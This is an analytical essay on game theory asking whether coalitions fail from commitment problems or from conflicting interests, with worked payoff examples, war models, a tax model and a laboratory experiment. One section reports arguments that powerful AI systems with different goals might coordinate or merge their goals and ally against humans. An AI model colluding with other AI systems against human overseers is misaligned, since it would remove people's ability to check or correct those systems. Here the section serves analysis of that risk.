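# Commitment problems and conflicting interests: why the causes of coalition failure cannot be cleanly separated

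## Two explanations for a failed coalition

A coalition is a group whose members act together for a gain that each would find harder to get alone. States form coalitions to fight wars, and political parties form them to govern. Many break up early, and people who study why tend to cite one of two causes. Either the members had conflicting interests, or they had a commitment problem, meaning that a deal that suited everyone fell through because someone stood to gain by breaking it later and the others expected this.

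An invented case shows how hard it can be to choose between the two explanations. Ruth and Sam, both builders, are converting a warehouse into flats. Ruth does the structure, Sam does the interiors, and they have shaken hands on an equal split of the profit. The building is in Sam's name. A month in, before the roof is on, Ruth takes another job and does not come back.

A neighbour who knows them both blames a clash of interests. Sam always thought that kitchens and bathrooms sell a flat and that he deserved more than half, while Ruth thought that nobody buys a flat without a roof. In the neighbour's view, two people who each want the bigger share will eventually fall out.

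Ruth's accountant disagrees. She points out that Ruth and Sam would both have done better to finish, and both knew it. But once the roof was on, Ruth would have had nothing left to bargain with, and Sam could have reopened the split. The accountant says Ruth would have stayed if she had had a contract that a court would uphold, rather than just a handshake.

Neither of them has a fact wrong. Both accounts include Sam's wish for more than half, which the neighbour treats as the cause of the break-up and the accountant as the reason the handshake gave so little assurance. David Hume's eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature* describes both causes in one passage. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would profit if they brought in both harvests together. "I have no kindness for you, and know you have as little for me," one thinks, and since he cannot count on any return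 for his labour, he does not help. Both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security." A reader could blame the lack of kindness or the lack of security, and the farmer mentions both.

### What Ruth and Sam stood to gain

A payoff is a number that represents how much a party values an outcome. Here it is money, in thousands of pounds, counted from the day Ruth has to decide about the roof.

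| Outcome | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the equal split | 50 | 50 |
| Ruth finishes the roof, then Sam reopens the split | 10 | 70 |
| They part and take other work | 30 | 30 |

The middle row adds up to 80 instead of 100 because a quarrel delays the sale. The bottom row shows each builder's outside option, which is what that builder gets by staying out of the coalition.

Moving from the bottom row to the top row makes both Sam and Ruth better off, so a mutually beneficial deal was possible. Economists call a change that helps at least one party and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement. Sam and Ruth also had diverging interests, meaning that they rank at least two reachable outcomes in opposite order. Sam likes the middle row best and Ruth likes it least.

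Ruth could refuse to work with Sam without being sure that he would cheat her. If she thinks he will reopen the split with probability *q* once she finishes the roof, her expected payoff from finishing it is 50(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, which is less than her outside option of 30 when *q* is greater than one half. Sam could therefore lose her even if he fully meant to keep his word, if she thought he was more likely than not to break it.

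Ruth lacked enforcement, which is the penalty a party expects for breaking the deal, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Sam gains 20 by reopening the split, so any expected penalty above 20 would have held him to it. A court is only one source of such penalties. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that many agreements hold only because cheating now would destroy the chance of later agreements that are worth more. If Sam had wanted Ruth for his next three buildings, the handshake might have been enough. But then the strength of the enforcement would have depended on Sam's interests.

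Sam would also have gained from a penalty on his own cheating, because he would have received 50 instead of 30 and would not have incurred the penalty as long as he kept the deal. The University of Chicago lecture slides *Commitment Problems* make the same point with a supplier who must invest before the price is settled. The supplier produces *e* units at a cost of (*c*/2)*e*², and the buyer values each unit at α. The supplier's outside option is to keep the goods for its own use, which gives it only β per unit, less than α. Once the goods exist, the buyer has no reason to offer more than β. The supplier foresees this and produces β/*c* units, although producing α/*c* would maximize their combined gain.

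When α is 10, β is 4 and *c* is 1, the supplier makes 4 units and earns a profit of 8, while the buyer earns 24. If the buyer commits in advance to a price of 5, the supplier makes 5 units and earns 12.5, while the buyer earns 25. Both do better because the buyer gave up the freedom to bargain hard later. Yet the whole problem arose from the buyer's interest in a low price, and a buyer who cared as much about the supplier's profit as about its own would not have needed to commit.

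### Harmony, pure opposition and the ground between

Diverging interests alone do not make a coalition fail. In *After Hegemony*, a study of how states cooperate on trade and money, Keohane (1984) distinguishes harmony from cooperation, two ideas that people tend to confuse in everyday speech. In harmony, each party pursues its own ends without considering the others, and this automatically helps them reach theirs. His standard example is the idealised market of the classical economists, where nobody's actions damage anybody else. Cooperation takes place only where the parties see their policies as actually or potentially in conflict, and it consists in adjusting those policies to one another. If they make no attempt to adjust, the result is discord.

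On this definition, cooperation can occur only where there is conflict. Keohane's example is trade among friendly countries. They have a large common interest in trade, since consumers gain from cheap imports and producers gain from larger markets. This interest does not automatically produce the harmony a naive observer might expect, because some industries lose when trade shifts. Governments protect those industries, which pushes costs onto other countries, and then negotiate to limit the damage.

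Ruth and Sam would be in harmony if they owned adjoining buildings and each repaired their own. Ruth's new roof would keep Sam's party wall dry, Sam's new windows would raise the value of Ruth's flats, and neither would need a promise from the other.

The extreme case is pure opposition, where whatever one party gains, the other loses. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treated this as a special case that would not arise even in war, except in a war of complete extermination. The warehouse becomes such a case if the finished flats would bring in only 60. Any split that gives Ruth more than her outside option of 30 then leaves Sam with less than his, so there is no joint gain for a contract to protect.

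Schelling placed mixed-motive games between the extremes. (A "game" here is any situation in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.) He suggested plotting every outcome as a point, with one party's payoff on one axis and the other's on the other. In pure opposition the points lie on a line that slopes down, and where interests coincide they lie on a line that slopes up. A mixed game has at least one pair of points joined by a line that slopes down and at least one pair joined by a line that slopes up. The warehouse is a mixed game because both payoffs rise from parting to the equal split, while Sam's rises and Ruth's falls from the equal split to the reopened one.

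Schelling's upward-sloping case differs slightly from Keohane's harmony, in which the parties do not need to coordinate. Two friends who want only to meet, and do not care where, rank all outcomes identically, but they still have to coordinate or they may wait at different stations.

A coalition by definition offers a joint gain, so its partners' interests cannot be purely opposed. They seldom align completely either, because somebody has to do the work and somebody has to divide the proceeds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that bargaining always involves some conflict of interest, because each side wants the best terms it can get even when any agreement is better than none. Conflict can also easily arise between partners who had only a shared interest. Schelling observed that this happens when one partner in a common venture can threaten to sabotage it unless the other pays.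 Coalitions therefore involve mixed motives, except possibly when the partners truly want the same thing.

One method still seems to keep the two causes apart. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) starts from the fact that no higher authority holds states to their promises, so fear of a breach can block a deal that would leave all of them better off. But Oye warned against assuming that such a deal exists, and advised checking first that the parties prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal. If even one of them does not, the case is a deadlock, in which no feasible arrangement leaves every party better off than its outside option. If both the United States and the Soviet Union prefer an arms race to arms control, for example, there is no failed promise to explain. "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock," Oye wrote, adapting the advice given to medical students to consider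 common diagnoses before rare ones.

This is good advice, and it would stop an analyst from blaming weak promises for the failure over the 60,000-pound warehouse. It helps less with the original warehouse. A worthwhile deal existed in that case, which rules out deadlock, but interests still diverged and enforcement was still missing. Oye's check separates failures where no deal was possible from failures where one was, but much conflict of interest remains in the second group.

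In the preface to the 1980 edition of his book, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a minister in Britain's Labour government and was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey had always known that conflict could exist alongside common interest, but he had thought the two were "essentially separable" until he read Schelling's book and saw that they could be aspects of one structure. Schelling admitted that he had not realised the idea needed stating.

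### Why the division matters for AI

The choice between the neighbour's account and the accountant's now has practical importance in arguments about AI. Some people hope that in a world with many powerful AI systems, the systems' different goals will keep them in check. According to Bayesian Investor's post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIwill reproduce something like the checks and balances of the US constitution. The post also describes a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, that such systems would cooperate well enough to function as a single one, leaving humans to face an unchecked government.

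Part of the case for the worry concerns promises. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, and pay to bargain and enforce contracts, or they can merge and avoid some of those costs, though a merged firm has more trouble making its managers serve its owners. Dai thought merging might suit two AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to act for both. He later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to combine their goals in this way would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. A passage that PromptRiskDB, an online database of AI threats, credits to Gabriel (2024) makes the more modest claim that AI assistants can make commitments that others can verify.

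The argument is then roughly that human alliances often collapse, largely because people and states cannot bind themselves to agreements. Because AIs could, the argument goes, AIs with different goals would stay allied where humans would have split, and they might do so against humans.

Not everyone who expects such an alliance relies on this chain. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* cites colonial powers that hated each other but cooperated against the peoples they colonised, without any special means of commitment. Where the argument does rely on the chain, its strength depends heavily on what share of failures "largely" means. If weak commitment brought down ninety of a hundred failed human alliances, AIs with perfect contracts would avoid most of the breakdowns known from history, and a plan that counts on AIs falling out with each other looks poor.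 If it brought down only ten, AIs could still have the quarrels that ended the other ninety.

The inference therefore seems to require knowing what proportion of human coalition failures came from weak commitment rather than conflicting interests. Anyone calculating that proportion would have to classify Ruth and Sam's failure as one or the other, and the neighbour and the accountant could each defend a different answer. Can the proportion be measured at all? If it can be measured only in part, or only for some kinds of failure, what should someone ask instead to find out whether a coalition of AIs would hold?

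## Finding the divergence inside a commitment problem

The accountant's explanation of the warehouse, in which Ruth left because nothing bound Sam to his word, closely resembles one used in the study of war. Wars are destructive, and governments know this before they start one. Both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever division of land or influence a war would produce, and keep their armies and cities intact. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

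He illustrated the puzzle with two people who may keep $100 if they can agree how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon concluded that rational states should seldom face a true deadlock, which conflicts with Oye's advice to suspect deadlock first. But his argument depends on the $40 that the two would lose by fighting. Partners who merely decline to form a coalition may lose nothing, so the 60,000-pound warehouse could be a deadlock.

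Fearon thought that essentially two things could stop parties from reaching a better deal when one exists. One is private information, as when each side hides its true strength to bargain harder. The other is a commitment problem, which he defined as a situation where states cannot attain a bargain they would all prefer because at least one of them "would have an incentive to renege on the terms." Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a similar definition. States may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement and may have incentives to break it, and those incentives can undermine agreements that both sides prefer to fighting.

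Both definitions join two conditions:

- Every party prefers the deal to no deal.
- When the time comes to perform, at least one party gains by reneging, even after it has counted any penalty.

The original warehouse example meets both conditions, because both builders do better under an equal split than by parting, and Sam gains by renegotiating the split once the roof is on.

The second condition is a claim about what somebody will want. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a Political Violence at a Glance blog post for general readers, the problem starts when the parties know that they "will prefer to renege." Fearon traced the lack of trust to "a structure of preferences and opportunities," and he assumed that the states in his models understand each other's motives perfectly. Neither condition mentions conflicting interests, which may be why people treat a commitment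 problem as a rival explanation.

His simplest case is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather they both live in peace than risk dying in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim cannot retaliate later. An effective sheriff would solve the problem, but so would a change in the gunslingers' preferences that left neither wanting to shoot the other.

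Fearon also gave the example of the Winter War. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Both governments clearly wanted to avoid a war, but the Finns refused to give up the islands, largely because they feared Stalin would use his improved position to press for more. Fearon suggested only that Stalin's inability to commit himself may have contributed to the war. Even on that reading, the Finns feared what Stalin would want once he held the islands.

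### Why a shared ranking leaves no temptation

Could a deal ever fail for lack of commitment between parties who want exactly the same things? Suppose that all the parties rank the reachable outcomes, gambles included, in the same order. Suppose also that they keep this ranking until the deal is complete, that they share the same beliefs about what each action will lead to, and that they have agreed on the outcome at the top of their ranking. Then:

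1. One party's turn to perform arrives. If it performs, it expects the agreed outcome, because it shares the beliefs on which the parties made the deal. If it deviates, it expects some other outcome.
2. The agreed outcome stood at the top of everyone's ranking when they made the deal. Nobody's ranking has changed, so it still stands at the top for the party whose turn it is.
3. That party therefore cannot gain by deviating.
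4. The others can follow the same reasoning, so they have no cause to stay out of the deal for fear of a breach.

The second condition for a commitment problem fails at step 3, and this happens without any court, contract or reputation.

Real partners often agree to a plan that isn't the best available. If they later find one that everyone prefers, switching to it is a renegotiation rather than a breach. Suppose Ruth and Sam agree to sell the flats in spring, and Sam then finds that selling in autumn would bring each of them 60 instead of 50. Sam would gain by departing from the deal, but so would Ruth, so they change the date once he tells her.

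A shorter proof does not assume that the parties chose the best outcome. A departure from the deal counts as a breach only if somebody loses by it. The party that breaks the deal prefers the breach to the deal, while the party that loses prefers the deal. They rank two reachable outcomes in opposite order, so their interests diverge.

The party that loses from a breach must also end up worse off than if it had stayed out, or the fear of a breach would not keep it out. If Ruth expected 35 instead of 10 after a reopened split, she might resent Sam, but she would still finish the roof.

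When people with a single aim seem to have a commitment problem, one of the proof's assumptions has usually failed. A partner whose ranking changes halfway through may come to want something nobody wanted at the start. Partners with different beliefs may disagree about which action serves their shared aim, or one may fear a motive the other does not have. And partners who never settled on one plan can fail to meet although both want to, like the two friends who wait at different stations.

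The divergence may also lie inside one of the parties. Powell described a country whose ruling faction goes to war because winning would improve its chance of staying in power, although the country as a whole would do better to settle. A rival faction could in principle keep the peace by promising the rulers a share of what peace would save, but once in power it would have no reason to keep that promise. An analyst who treats the country as a single actor will see a government rejecting a good settlement and miss the conflict between two factions that both want to rule.

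### How much enforcement or alignment is enough

The proof shows that some divergence must be present, but not how much a coalition can survive. In an example with simpler numbers than the warehouse's, two partners get 3 each if they work alone, and 5 each if they work together and both keep the deal. One partner performs first. The other can then betray the first, getting 7 and leaving the first with 0.

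The temptation, which is the second partner's gain from breaking the deal before subtracting any penalty, is 7 − 5 = 2. If the first partner expects a betrayal, it stays out, because it would get 0 by joining and 3 by staying out. Both partners then get 3, although both would have preferred 5.

Enforcement and alignment can change this result. Enforcement is the second partner's expected penalty, *F*. Alignment is a weight, *w*, for how much the second partner values its partner's payoff relative to its own. A weight of 0 means indifference and 1 means a fully shared aim.

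If the second partner keeps the deal, it values the outcome at 5 for itself plus *w* times its partner's 5. If it betrays, it gets 7 minus the penalty, and its partner's payoff of 0 adds nothing. It therefore keeps the deal if

5 + 5*w* ≥ 7 − *F*, which is the same as *F* + 5*w* ≥ 2.

A partner who values the two options equally is assumed here to keep its word.

| Penalty *F* | Alignment weight *w* | Value of keeping the deal | Value of betraying | Second partner's choice |
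|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | Betrays |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Keeps |
| 0 | 0.4 | 7 | 7 | Keeps |
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | Keeps |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 6 | Betrays |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Keeps |

A penalty of 2 saves the coalition even if the partners care nothing for each other, as Ruth's accountant would expect. An alignment weight of 0.4 saves it without any penalty, which the neighbour could cite as proof that conflicting interests were the problem. A penalty of 1 combined with a weight of 0.2 also works. With a penalty of 1 and a weight of only 0.1, the coalition fails, but raising either the penalty to 1.5 or the weight to 0.2 would save it.

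The condition includes only the second partner's penalty and weight, because only the second partner has a promise to break. *Commitment Problems* uses this feature to distinguish a commitment problem from a pure externality, where people's actions harm others as a side effect. Both players in a commitment problem can gain if one of them becomes able to commit, whereas with a pure externality everyone would need to be able to commit.

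The 5 in front of *w* is the harm a betrayal does to the partner, whose payoff drops from 5 to 0. In general, the tempted party keeps a deal if the penalty plus *w* times the harm to its partner is at least as large as the temptation. In the warehouse, Sam's temptation is 20 and the harm to Ruth is 40, so he keeps his word if *F* + 40*w* ≥ 20. Without a penalty, he would have to care at least half as much about Ruth's money as about his own.

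Alignment therefore protects a coalition best against wasteful betrayals, which do a lot of damage for a small gain. It helps much less when a betrayal only transfers money from the partner to the betrayer. If the betrayer in the small example ended up with 7.5 and the betrayed partner with 2.5, the gain and the harm would both be 2.5, and without a penalty the deal would hold only with a weight of at least 1.

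In the original example, partners can be far from full agreement and still have no commitment problem. If both have a weight of 0.5, each values mutual good faith at 7.5 and its own betrayal at 7, so neither would betray the other. Their interests still diverge, because each would rather be the betrayer than the betrayed, which it values at only 3.5.

The coalition can also hold with no alignment at all. With a weight of 0 and a penalty of 3, the second partner gets 5 by keeping the deal and 4 by breaking it (7 minus the penalty), so it keeps the deal. It would break the deal if it could escape the penalty. This shows that interests can diverge without causing a commitment problem, even though every commitment problem involves diverging interests.

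The penalty aligns the partners' interests only on whether to keep the deal, which both now prefer to do. Even with the penalty, the second partner would rather betray than work alone (4 against 3), while the first would rather work alone than be betrayed (3 against 0). They would also want different divisions of the 10 if they had to renegotiate, and a penalty for breaking a deal doesn't determine what its terms should be.

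### When one side is growing stronger

The case for treating commitment as a separate cause is strongest when the parties' conflict stays fixed and only the credibility of their promises changes. Fearon and Powell both analysed such a situation, in which one state is rising and the other declining. A two-period version is enough to show how it works.

In each period, the two sides divide a prize worth 1. Either can start a war, which costs each side *c*, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and any later one. The declining side would win a war with probability *p*₁ in the first period and a lower probability, *p*₂, in the second.

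If the declining side fights at once, it expects 2*p*₁ − *c*. If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive in the first period is the entire prize, worth 1. The second period is harder, because the rising side will by then be stronger. It could fight and expect 1 − *p*₂ − *c*, so it will not settle for less than that, whatever it promised earlier. At most *p*₂ + *c* is left for the declining side, which therefore fights at once if

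2*p*₁ − *c* > 1 + *p*₂ + *c*.

Suppose the declining side would win today with probability 0.9, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth 1.7 to the declining side. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.3, it can get at most 1.4 from peace, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.8, it can get as much as 1.9 from peace, so it does not fight. It chooses war whenever its chance will fall below 0.6.

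Both sides could do better than war in either case. The rising side could give up the whole first prize and promise 0.8 of the second. The declining side would then get 1.8 instead of 1.7, and the rising side would get 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it expects from an immediate war. But if the declining side's chance of winning drops to 0.3, it cannot rely on that promise. By then it would expect only 0.2 from fighting, so the rising side could keep 0.8 of the second prize instead of the agreed 0.2. As Fearon stressed, a declining state in this position attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked.

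Powell's more general version compares the growth in what the rising side can secure by fighting with what a war would waste. Bargaining breaks down when the growth is larger than the waste. In the example, the rising side can secure 0.1 in the first period and, if the declining side's chance drops to 0.3, 0.6 in the second. That growth of 0.5 is larger than the 0.2 a war would waste, so bargaining breaks down. If the declining side's chance drops only to 0.8, the rising side can still secure only 0.1 in the second period, so there is no growth and no reason for a war.

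Powell found this comparison in models of coups, long civil wars and preventive wars. It also covers surprise attacks, because a state that negotiates instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first. *Commitment Problems* applies similar reasoning to a small group that can fight before a larger one consolidates its power. Its examples include the Serbs of Krajina, who tried to break away from Croatia after it declared independence in 1991.

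Powell discusses another of Fearon's results, about land that adds to the military strength of whoever holds it. If each small piece of territory changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side takes a little more each time and the other never finds it worthwhile to fight. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. The two states want the same land whether or not it contains the pass.

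These models give a good reason to distinguish commitment problems from conflicting interests. In the two-period example, both sides want all of the prize, neither cares about the other, and the cost of war is the same whether the declining side's later chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.8. Yet they fight in only one of these cases, and their conflicting interests cannot explain the difference because they are the same in both. Powell warned that "commitment problem" would be little more than a catch-all label if the inability to commit led to conflict in a different way each time. Here the term is more informative because it points to the speed at which power is shifting, which an observer could try to estimate.

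But the war that does happen still involves a conflict of interest. If the rising side breaks its promise about the second prize, it gains 0.6 and the declining side loses 0.6. By the rule from the small example, it keeps the promise if *F* + 0.6*w* ≥ 0.6. A penalty of 0.6 would be enough. Without a penalty, the weight would have to be at least 1, because this betrayal only moves part of the prize from one side to the other. An analyst could therefore prevent the war in the model by only slowing the shift in power or only changing the interests.

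Fearon's discussion of 1914 includes both a commitment problem and a conflict of interests. German leaders were willing to risk a war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, and a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press its advantage there. Fearon describes the Balkans as a region where Austria and Russia "had conflicting interests," and without that conflict Russia would have had no reason to press its advantage. He also doubts that fear of Russia's growth alone caused the war. Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* explains wasteful government policies with a similar combination. These policies serve the groups in power at everyone else's expense, and no outside body can hold those groups to a promise to behave differently.

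In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang tested the shifting-power argument on students in Nanjing. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a share of 10 tokens to a declining player, who could accept or fight. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, gave the winner all 20 and ended the game. In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second.

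An immediate fight was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player (80 per cent of 20, minus 5). The rising player could hand over at most 10 in the first stage, and any plan it announced for the second stage was not binding. A declining player that wanted only to maximise its expected tokens should always have fought at once. The students did so in 56.6 per cent of rounds, and the announced plans had no detectable effect on their choice.

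Abbink and colleagues then ran a version in which the rising player's plan for the second stage was binding. The tokens, odds and cost of fighting stayed the same, but the rate of early fights fell to 44.3 per cent, which is fair evidence that the ability to commit matters. In a third version, without binding plans, they lowered the declining player's first-stage chance of winning to 70 per cent, which made an immediate fight worth only 9 tokens. The rate of early fights was 41.0 per cent. In theory, early fights should have disappeared in both versions.

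The rising players' offers explain part of the gap. When plans were binding, a total offer of 11 tokens was enough to match the value of a fight, but in 42.2 per cent of rounds the rising player offered less. Declining players fought at once in 59.8 per cent of those rounds, compared with 31.8 per cent when the offer was 11 or more. More than half of the early fights in this version therefore followed an offer that was too low, even though the rising player could have made a binding offer that was high enough.

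## Checking cases where partners seem to share an aim

The students in Nanjing were competing for the same tokens, so their interests clearly diverged. The claim that every commitment problem involves diverging interests is harder to defend when the parties seem to want the same thing. In a famous example from economics, a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare makes them a promise that would suit everyone, but the citizens are right not to believe it.

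### A benevolent government and its savers

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in 1977. Fischer built a simple model of it in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (1980). Chari's *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (1988) adapted Fischer's model into one that needs only a few numbers.

Many identical consumers each start with 10 units of goods, which they can eat or store. Each stored unit grows to 1.5 units by the second stage, when consumers also work and produce one unit of goods for each unit of labour. The government then has to raise 16 units per person by taxing stored goods (the capital tax) and wages. The capital tax can raise at most 15 units per person, so the government always needs some wage tax. It wants to keep the wage tax low because it discourages work, whereas taxing goods that are already stored can't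 change how much people chose to store.

Suppose first that the government can bind itself to a capital tax before anyone decides how much to store. Consumers will store everything as long as each stored unit leaves them at least 1 unit after tax. The highest rate that allows this is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. Everyone stores all 10 units, which grow to 15. The capital tax then raises 5, and wage taxes raise the other 11.

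If the government cannot bind itself, it sets the tax after consumers have stored their goods. By then its best choice is to take all 15 units and raise only 1 from wages. Consumers foresee this, so they eat their 10 units at the start and store nothing, and wage taxes have to raise all 16 units.

Chari does not specify how much people dislike work. If working *l* units lowers a consumer's welfare by *l*²/200, consumers work 100 units with no wage tax and proportionally less as the tax rises. Each consumer's welfare, meaning goods eaten minus *l*²/200, is then as follows.

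| Outcome | Capital tax raises | Wage tax raises | Wage tax rate | Welfare per consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 5 | 11 | 12.6% | 48.21 |
| Government breaks it after everyone has stored | 15 | 1 | 1.0% | 48.99 |
| Nobody stores anything | 0 | 16 | 20.0% | 42.00 |

Once everyone has stored their goods, breaking the promise makes every consumer better off. The government does not break it to enrich itself at the public's expense, and Chari stresses that the government's preferences have not changed. The shorter proof in the previous section does not cover this case because it depends on someone losing from the breach, and here nobody does.

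In *Time Consistency and Policy*, Prescott, Kehoe and Chari (1988) argue that the consumers' interests diverge from one another. Economists often describe a population by a single typical member. They warn that this can make the population look like a team, even though each consumer cares only about his or her own consumption.

Suppose one consumer among a million expects the government to take everything in store. If she stores her 10 units, she loses them, and her share of the resulting cut in wage taxes is too small to notice. If she eats them, she is 10 units better off. If everyone else stores, her welfare is 58.99 and theirs is 48.99. Each consumer would most like to be the only one who stores nothing, so even identical consumers rank some reachable outcomes in opposite order.

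In a true team, each consumer would value everyone's consumption equally. She would store her 10 units whatever the tax rate, because turning them into 15 helps the group no matter who receives them. She would also work as hard as if there were no wage tax, since the revenue pays for something the group has to buy anyway. The government would not need to promise anything, and welfare would be 49.00 per consumer, slightly above any figure in the table.

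*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Equilibrium Policy Selection* (Cooley and Smith, 1989) reaches a similar result in a formal model. The government and a private agent at each date can form coalitions and coordinate their actions, but cannot bind their future selves. When the two have identical preferences, the outcome is the same as if the government had used a tax that people could not reduce by working or saving less. When their preferences differ, the problem returns even though they cooperate. This supports the point about teams well, but the model also gives the parties a way to coordinate, and a shared aim might not have been enough by itself.

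Other economists describe such models as free of conflict. Guillermo Calvo's 1978 model of a monetary economy assumes that public and private objectives do not conflict. Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, lists Calvo's model among four in which a benevolent government comes to prefer a new plan even though preferences stay fixed and everyone has perfect foresight. Tesfatsion's own model has one representative consumer, so on paper consumers cannot disagree.

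But Tesfatsion also finds that the government sticks to its plan if the consumer takes full account of how private choices affect the government's constraints, for example by lowering the wage tax it needs. If she were the only consumer, ignoring this effect would be a mistake, because her savings would pay her own tax bill. Ignoring it makes sense only if she represents many people, none of whose individual savings matter to the budget. So the model describes either many people with separate interests or one person who has miscalculated. Neither is a case of parties with a shared aim and correct beliefs failing to keep a deal.

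Another of Tesfatsion's results fits the longer proof in the previous section, which assumed that the parties had agreed on the best available outcome. If a market economy can support the best feasible path at the start, the government will keep following that path later. The one-third capital tax was not part of such a path. It gave each consumer 48.21 when 49.00 was technically possible, so the government could gain by changing course.

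A team whose members all pursue one objective and still cannot keep to their plan would be a real exception. The title of *Time inconsistency in time-dependent team games* (1991) suggests such a case but is not enough to establish one. The MaRDI portal, a mathematics database, classes the paper under open-loop Stackelberg games, in which a leader sets out a whole course of action at the start and followers respond to it. If the followers share the leader's objective, they will respond exactly as the leader would want, so the plan is the best one for the whole team, and the rest of it is still the best way to finish at any later date. The leader would want to change it only if the objective itself changed with the date or if the followers were pursuing something else.

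The claim still holds in the capital-tax case, but the conflicting interests may be among the people who receive a promise. Analysts should therefore compare the recipients' interests, even when the party making the promise wishes all of them well.

The government can also become trustworthy without any change in what the consumers want. Chari shows this by repeating the model without end. Consumers store their goods as long as the government has always kept to the low tax, and never store again after a breach. With the numbers in the table, a breach brings a single gain of 0.79 and a loss of 6.21 in every later period. The government therefore keeps its promise if it values each period at least about 11 per cent as much as the one before. This fails if everyone knows which period is the last. The government would break its promise in that period, so it has no reason to keep it in the period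 before, and so on back to the start. A delay also works in Chari's repeated model. If a new tax takes effect only in the following period, the government sets it before consumers decide how much to store, and it chooses the low rate.

### One person on two different days

A person seems able to have a commitment problem alone, without a partner whose interests could diverge from their own. Ulysses, for example, wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him steer towards them. He ordered his sailors to block their own ears with wax, tie him to the mast and not release him until the ship was safely past.

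The economist Robert Strotz studied people like this in the mid-1950s. In a simple example, Ruth plans on Sunday to spend Monday on a tedious job. The effort is worth −6 to her, and the job pays 10 on Tuesday. On any given day, she counts whatever comes later at half its value. On Sunday the effort and the pay are both in the future, so she values the plan at half of 10 − 6, which is 2. On Monday the effort counts in full but the pay still counts at half, so she values the job at 5 − 6, or −1, and doesn't do it, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

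On Sunday Ruth wants to do the job the next day, but when Monday comes she would rather skip it. If Sunday's Ruth and Monday's Ruth count as two parties, their interests conflict and the rule from the previous section applies. Breaking the plan gains Monday's Ruth 1 and leaves Sunday's Ruth 2 worse off, so the job gets done if *F* + 2*w* ≥ 1. Ruth could raise *F* by leaving a deposit with a friend, who keeps it if she does not turn up. She would need no deposit if *w* were at least ½, meaning that on Monday she gave what she wanted on Sunday at least half as much weight as what she wants on Monday.

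The claim can still be refuted when Ruth is split into two selves to supply the second party it needs. It could not be if every change of plan counted as a conflict between selves, but Strotz's work provides a check. According to Chari, Strotz showed that if a person's tastes stay the same, a plan that was best at the start remains best at every later date. The claim therefore predicts that people with stable tastes will not need to tie themselves down, and it would be wrong if they did. An observer can also check directly whether Ruth's two selves disagree, by asking her on both days whether she wants to do the job.

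Strotz's decision maker and the government in the capital-tax model are more alike than Chari's contrast between them suggests. Chari says that tastes stay fixed in the capital-tax model and that the trouble arises because "there is more than one decision maker." But *Time consistent institutional design* (2015) describes problems of the Kydland and Prescott kind as ones in which decision makers at different dates disagree about which promises are best to make and keep. Before consumers have saved anything, a government wants to protect their savings. Afterwards, the savings exist whatever it does, so it would rather tax them, even though its concern for the public hasn't changed.

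The claim still holds in Strotz's case if "party" can also mean one person or one government at a particular date. Coalitions need this amendment too, because two people may want the same thing when a deal is offered, yet one may stay out because he expects the other to want something different in a year. A group that merges its members' goals into one could face similar shifts, although Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, dispute a claim that such groups generally do.

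A coalition can sometimes give its members the commitment they lack on their own. If Ruth and a friend both tend to skip tedious jobs, they might agree to work side by side and to end the arrangement as soon as either stays at home. The prospect of working alone again then discourages each from skipping. The arrangement works only if each values the company enough and knows about her own weakness.

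### Two hunters who both want the stag

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but who may each be drawn away by a hare. Game theorists turned this into a two-player game called the stag hunt. The payoffs below come from Robert Aumann's 1990 paper *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. In each cell, Anna's payoff comes before Ben's.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
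|---|---|---|
| Anna hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Anna hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

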